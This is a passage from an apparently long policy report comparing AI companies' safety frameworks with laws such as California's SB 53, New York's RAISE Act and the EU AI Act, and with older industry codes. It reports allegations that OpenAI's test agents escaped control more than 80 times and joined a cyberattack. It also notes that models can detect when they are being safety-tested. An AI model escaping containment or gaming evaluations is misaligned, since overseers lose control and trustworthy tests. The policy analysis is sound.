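Signatories define their own levels of risk and can revise them if they give reasons. But in the earlier example, even if the company raised its threshold from 50% to 70%, the European Commission could still decide that it had failed to reduce the risk of a biological attack. The Commission could then demand safeguards, restrict the model or impose a fine. It has had the power to fine these companies only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will use that power.

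| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who must have a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk |
| What they must publish | Framework, changes with reasons, model reports | Same framework and reports | Summaries, where needed |
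| Enforcer | Attorney general | Financial services department and attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a company move its own thresholds? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it must still reduce the risk |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is €300 million.

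In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies that signed the European code as complying with the state's requirements. SB 53 has no such exemption from its framework requirements.

### Which parts are absorbed, and which replaced?

Laws have absorbed some parts of the AI frameworks, which stay in use but are now binding, and have replaced others.

| Subject | Earlier position | Position in December 2026 | Result |
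|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Companies promised this at Seoul | California requires it | Replacement |
| Following the framework | Companies gave their word | California requires it; New York will from January | Absorption |
| Assessing and reducing severe risks | Companies' frameworks | The EU's AI Act requires it | Replacement, in the EU |
| The European code's detailed methods | No earlier code | Signatories can use them to show that they obey the Act | Absorption from the start |
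| Choosing thresholds and when to pause | Companies decided | Companies still decide in the American states | Still voluntary |

The last row covers the decisions that matter most for safety. An American AI company can still lower its obligations by revising its framework. Australian insurers can't do the same with genetic tests, because Australia made it an offence for them to use unfavourable results, whatever their own code allowed.

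### Has anyone enforced a framework?

In February 2026, Fortune reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by departing from its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first public allegation of this kind, and no penalty appears to have followed.

The dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework shows how much could depend on drafting. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption could protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied. But it covers only statements, not the separate duty to follow the framework, so it would not obviously excuse a failure to apply the safeguards. To decide whether OpenAI had breached that duty, a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

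Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake. This is probably because another late change to the bill limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

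### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its title page the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

The case matters for safety frameworks because part of it concerns what OpenAI told the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

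The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

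If California wins on this point, companies will be answerable for safety promises they make outside their frameworks, such as in blog posts. A company also could not avoid this kind of claim by revising its policy afterwards, because the claim depends on whether the company misled people at the time. But "internal policies" may not mean the published framework, so the case may not settle how courts will interpret a framework.

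The penalties could be small, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total would be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, how many people a misleading statement reached. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the violations. Such an order could affect the company's behaviour more than the penalties would.

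A few days earlier, four campaign groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If courts treat such warnings as admissions, companies may become less willing to publish them, and frank risk reports are one of the frameworks' main benefits.

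### Would federal law replace the state rules?

Congress could strengthen the state laws, override them, or do both. Under the *Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards were adequate. This would deal with the main gap in SB 53, because someone other than the company would judge a framework's content. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the bill would turn the states' approach into a single national framework and override other state laws.

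Other proposals would have overridden state laws without replacing them with comparable duties. According to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state regulation of AI. A coalition of 36 state attorneys general then opposed a similar provision in the annual defence bill, and the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into pre-emption. KPMG warns that state laws may also face challenges under Executive Order 14365. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply unless Congress, a court or an agency with the power to do so intervenes.

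Amodei proposed much stronger legislation in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would go well beyond writing the companies' frameworks into law, because the government could stop a project that a company's framework allowed.

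David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by hindering competitors. A compulsory wait would stop rivals from overtaking Anthropic by skipping safety work. This gives the charge some support, but it is also the safety argument for the rule, because Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly on the grounds that careless rivals would not stop. Anthropic would have to wait too, and a government able to block training could block Anthropic's. Details such as the cost to smaller developers and who chose the evaluators would help show whether the plan mainly protected the public or the leading companies.

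### The Paris Call

OpenAI signed a new set of voluntary promises in Paris on 9 November 2026, a week before California sued. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to create a common framework for managing risks, and to share information about serious incidents.

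*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the Call has no means of enforcement. The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and largely lets companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate. Its promise on shutdown mechanisms is more specific. If OpenAI or Anthropic copied that promise into its framework, SB 53 would require the company to honor it for as long as it remained there.

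## How far does the comparison with AI carry?

The record of the older codes suggests that AI companies will loosen the costliest promises in their safety frameworks, and sometimes break them, unless a law or other companies make that expensive. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies tended to keep a code when restraint was cheap, or when somebody could detect and punish a breach.
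2. AI safety frameworks can require very costly restraint.
3. Outsiders can barely check whether an AI company is exercising it.
4. AI companies are therefore likely to loosen or break their frameworks unless law or strong peers support them.

### Does the rule hold outside the codes it came from?

The rule about cost and punishment fits the 17 older codes partly because it was based on them, and only five of those codes have clear outside evidence. Codes from other industries are a fairer test of the rule.

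*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares several American security regimes, including the one for the electricity grid, where a single careless utility can endanger the rest. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry created a body to promote voluntary reliability standards. It could not enforce them, and some companies did not fully comply. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress gave it the power to penalise companies. The rule predicts this outcome, since the precautions cost money and nobody could punish a utility that skipped them.

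The payment card industry writes its own data security standard and certifies the firms that meet it. But independent tests found that some of the scanning tools used for certification missed known weaknesses, so firms with serious flaws could still pass. This also fits the rule, because the inspections could not reliably find breaches of the standard. Still, Mitch and colleagues warn that too little public data exists to tell which regimes produced the best security.

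### Is the restraint really costly?

Some safety work is compatible with commercial interests. Anthropic found its ASL-3 safeguards manageable, and customers reward models that are reliable in everyday use. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the market neglects rare catastrophes. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. More of them chose "much more" when the examples of safety research left out everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey measured opinion rather than spending, but it supports his argument.

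Promises to delay a model are the expensive ones to keep. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $3 billion if its rivals carried on, but only $500 million if they waited too. Breaking its promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust and legal trouble. If its rivals carry on, the company is $2 billion better off breaking the promise. If a common rule makes them all wait, it is $500 million better off keeping it. A common rule can therefore make a promise easier to keep by reducing the cost of delay, even if the penalty for breaking the promise stays the same.

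AI companies sometimes make sacrifices that nobody forces on them, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. Mowshowitz also credits the company with standing up for its beliefs in its confrontation with the US Department of War. He is more hopeful that a company will take a particular stand now than that it will keep a promise to take one later. These examples are good evidence that AI companies can restrain themselves, but they are less reassuring about safety frameworks, which consist largely of promises about future conduct.

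### How much can outsiders check?

AI companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. For this reason, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates their voluntary commitments as failing on accountability. It adds that the most capable models can often detect when they are in a safety test, so even a test run in good faith may give misleading results.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates how well four forms of governance would support 20 technical mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Industry self-regulation came last and was the only form that blocked any mechanisms. The three it blocked all depend on a trusted outsider to vouch for a company's claims. This result is partly due to the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry schemes with independent auditors.

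Outsiders can nevertheless see more of AI companies than they saw of British insurers. Anyone can test a released model, and METR had access to unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund, a third party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural promises. Outsiders see much less of the models that only a company's own staff use, and they usually can't check the company's judgement that a model remains below a threshold.

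The premises suggest that companies are more likely to loosen their frameworks than to breach them outright, because a company that can rewrite its framework seldom needs to break it. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher). Nineteen months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

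Even a law may not enforce a company's most important safety promises. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. On her account, the law holds Anthropic only to the thinner document, so the more detailed policy remains voluntary.

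### Which differences matter?

| Difference | The older record is probably |
|---|---|
| Insurers promised to ignore information, while AI companies promise to look for danger | Too hopeful |
| One AI company's restraint may achieve little if a rival goes ahead | Too hopeful |
| The harm may be vast and irreversible | Too hopeful about deterrence, slightly too gloomy about motives |
| AI has few leading companies | Too gloomy |
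| Some rivals are in other countries | Too hopeful |
| Companies revise AI frameworks within months | Uninformative about timing |

The easiest way for an insurer to comply with a genetics code was not to ask applicants about genetic tests. An AI company, by contrast, has to search its own product for dangerous abilities, and a careless search will find fewer of them. A company that didn't search at all would defeat the purpose of its framework, perhaps without anyone noticing.

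In AI, unlike in insurance, the protection from one company's restraint also depends on its competitors. If an insurer ignores a woman's BRCA1 result, she gets cover at the ordinary price, whatever other insurers do. But if an AI company holds back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a rival releases a similar model two months later, the public is protected for only two months. AI companies therefore have a respectable reason to loosen a promise when their competitors make none.

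The older industries had room to learn from their breaches. British insurers that had used unapproved genetic tests could have refunded the extra premiums, and the scandal led to a stricter promise. But nobody can undo a deadly epidemic or recall stolen model weights. The threat of having to pay damages is also weaker for harms this large, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

Widespread compliance would also be less reassuring in AI than in insurance. If 98% of insurers kept a code, most applicants would be safe, but a serious breach by a single AI company might cause a catastrophe. Suppose 12 AI companies each have an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one has a breach is 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). Good intentions don't remove this problem. Trout applies an idea called the unilateralist's curse, which is that the more people decide separately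 whether a risky action is safe, the likelier it is that one of them wrongly goes ahead.

On the other hand, AI executives and their families would be harmed by a global disaster, which gives the executives a motive for restraint that the older industries mostly lacked. An insurance executive, for example, loses nothing personally when an applicant pays too much.

Agreement should be easier in AI because there are few leading companies. One or two large companies may care enough about a shared benefit to bear more than their share of the cost, as King and Lenox's example of DuPont suggests. The older record offers some support, since the one promise that outside evidence shows was largely kept came from three credit bureaus.

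But the bureaus had no foreign competitors to worry about. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict American security rules could give an advantage to developers in China that don't face similar rules. Agreement among American companies would still help while they are well ahead, but it would be harder to maintain as foreign rivals caught up.

AI companies at least say they want to coordinate. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it. The signatures are evidence of goodwill, but signing required little of the companies.

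AI companies revise their frameworks within months, and California required the largest companies to follow theirs little more than two years after Anthropic published the first one. The older codes changed much more slowly, and laws took much longer to replace them, so their timetable is no guide to how fast AI frameworks will change or become law.

### What have others learned from nuclear power, aviation and chemicals?

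American nuclear power is a common example of an industry whose members police one another. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, describes how the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island convinced plant owners that one careless operator could ruin them all. They then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which grades plant operators. Owners must belong to the institute to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and its inspections affect their premiums. The institute once got two senior executives at a plant owner fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

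The owners also have money at stake in each other's safety. In a blog post on AI liability, Reddy explains that federal law makes every operator contribute to the cost of a major accident at any plant. Trout thinks a similar arrangement could work for AI, with the government requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together.

There are several objections to using the nuclear industry as a model for AI. The industry organised itself only after the accident at Three Mile Island, and its operators already carried liability insurance by then. A federal regulator could revoke a plant's licence, whereas American AI companies need no licence to operate. Many plant owners were utilities with their own territories, so they lost few customers by helping one another. Peer pressure can also keep problems hidden. When Three Mile Island's owner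 sued the plant's manufacturer, evidence embarrassing to both sides began to emerge, and other plant owners pushed them to settle out of court.

Aviation has also been proposed as a model for AI. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and argues that companies should not compete on safety. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) considers both aviation and clinical trials useful models, but notes that aviation's incident reporting is mandatory. Experts also disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says AI companies may hesitate to share information because the law is unclear about what they may tell each other.

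Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety. They chose industries where such initiatives had been key to improving safety, so their study can suggest how to run an industry body well, but not how often one succeeds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* started from a broader list and found that such efforts were rare, and that only six were both relevant to AI and reasonably well documented.

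The chemical industry's record is less encouraging. *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study by von Knebel written to inform AI standards, finds mixed evidence that the industry's programmes improved safety. He sees much of the benefit as indirect, through better company culture and shared knowledge. The industry's security code also helped shape a later federal programme against terrorist attacks on chemical plants. Von Knebel describes a choice between strict standards from the start, which satisfy the public, and light standards that tighten over time. The gradual approach is riskier for AI, because a catastrophe could come before the rules tighten.

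### Which safeguards does the comparison favour, and at what cost?

Outside audits would most directly address the problem of companies judging themselves, but auditors need access to secret models and security plans, which creates more opportunities for leaks. They also need enough staff. The US office that enforces health privacy rules, for example, lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews, but Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by promising to use them.

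An audit against a weak standard provides little assurance. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the framework is easy to satisfy. She prefers the model of American financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. But outside standards can lag behind the technology. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that international risk standards are often too abstract for frontier AI and are updated too slowly.

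Companies could also be required to get a second party's consent before loosening a promise, but not before tightening one. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026) proposes a system based on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect immediately, but the commission has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need its approval first, which often takes a few months.

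The choice between the two procedures would have mattered when Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4. If the change had counted as minor, a regulator could have reversed it within 60 days, but perhaps only after the release. If it had counted as major, Anthropic would have had to meet the broader standard or wait, possibly for months, even if its reasons were sound. A consent rule therefore needs a clear test of what counts as loosening. Like California's duty to comply, such a rule may also make companies promise less.

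Under Mark Thomas's plan, Congress would make the Frontier Model Forum the industry's regulator and require the largest developers to join. When he wrote in April 2026, every major developer except xAI was already a member, so compulsory membership would bring in the company with the simplest alleged breach. But an AI body might have only a dozen very powerful members, while FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, has more than 3,000. Thomas would add independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a government agency with the final say. These would reduce the risk that the companies write rules to suit themselves, though each would make the body slower or more expensive to run.

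Shared liability would give AI companies a financial reason to watch each other, as it does in nuclear power. But it would burden small developers most, and private insurance covers only a fraction of a catastrophe. According to Mark Thomas, private nuclear insurers together offer policies of just $500 million, so the government provides further coverage above that.

A fixed date for legislative review would make lawmakers return to the subject even without a scandal. Australia will review its ban on insurers' use of genetic results every five years, but Anthropic would revise its safety policy about 14 times in that period if it continued at its recent pace. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as slow. A yearly review would keep up better, but it would take up legislators' time and give lobbyists more chances to weaken the law.

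Officials went more than a decade without updating the cybersecurity guidance for the federal programme for chemical plants. Then the programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce the programme. A review of AI law should therefore have a deadline, but the existing rules should stay in force until legislators replace them.
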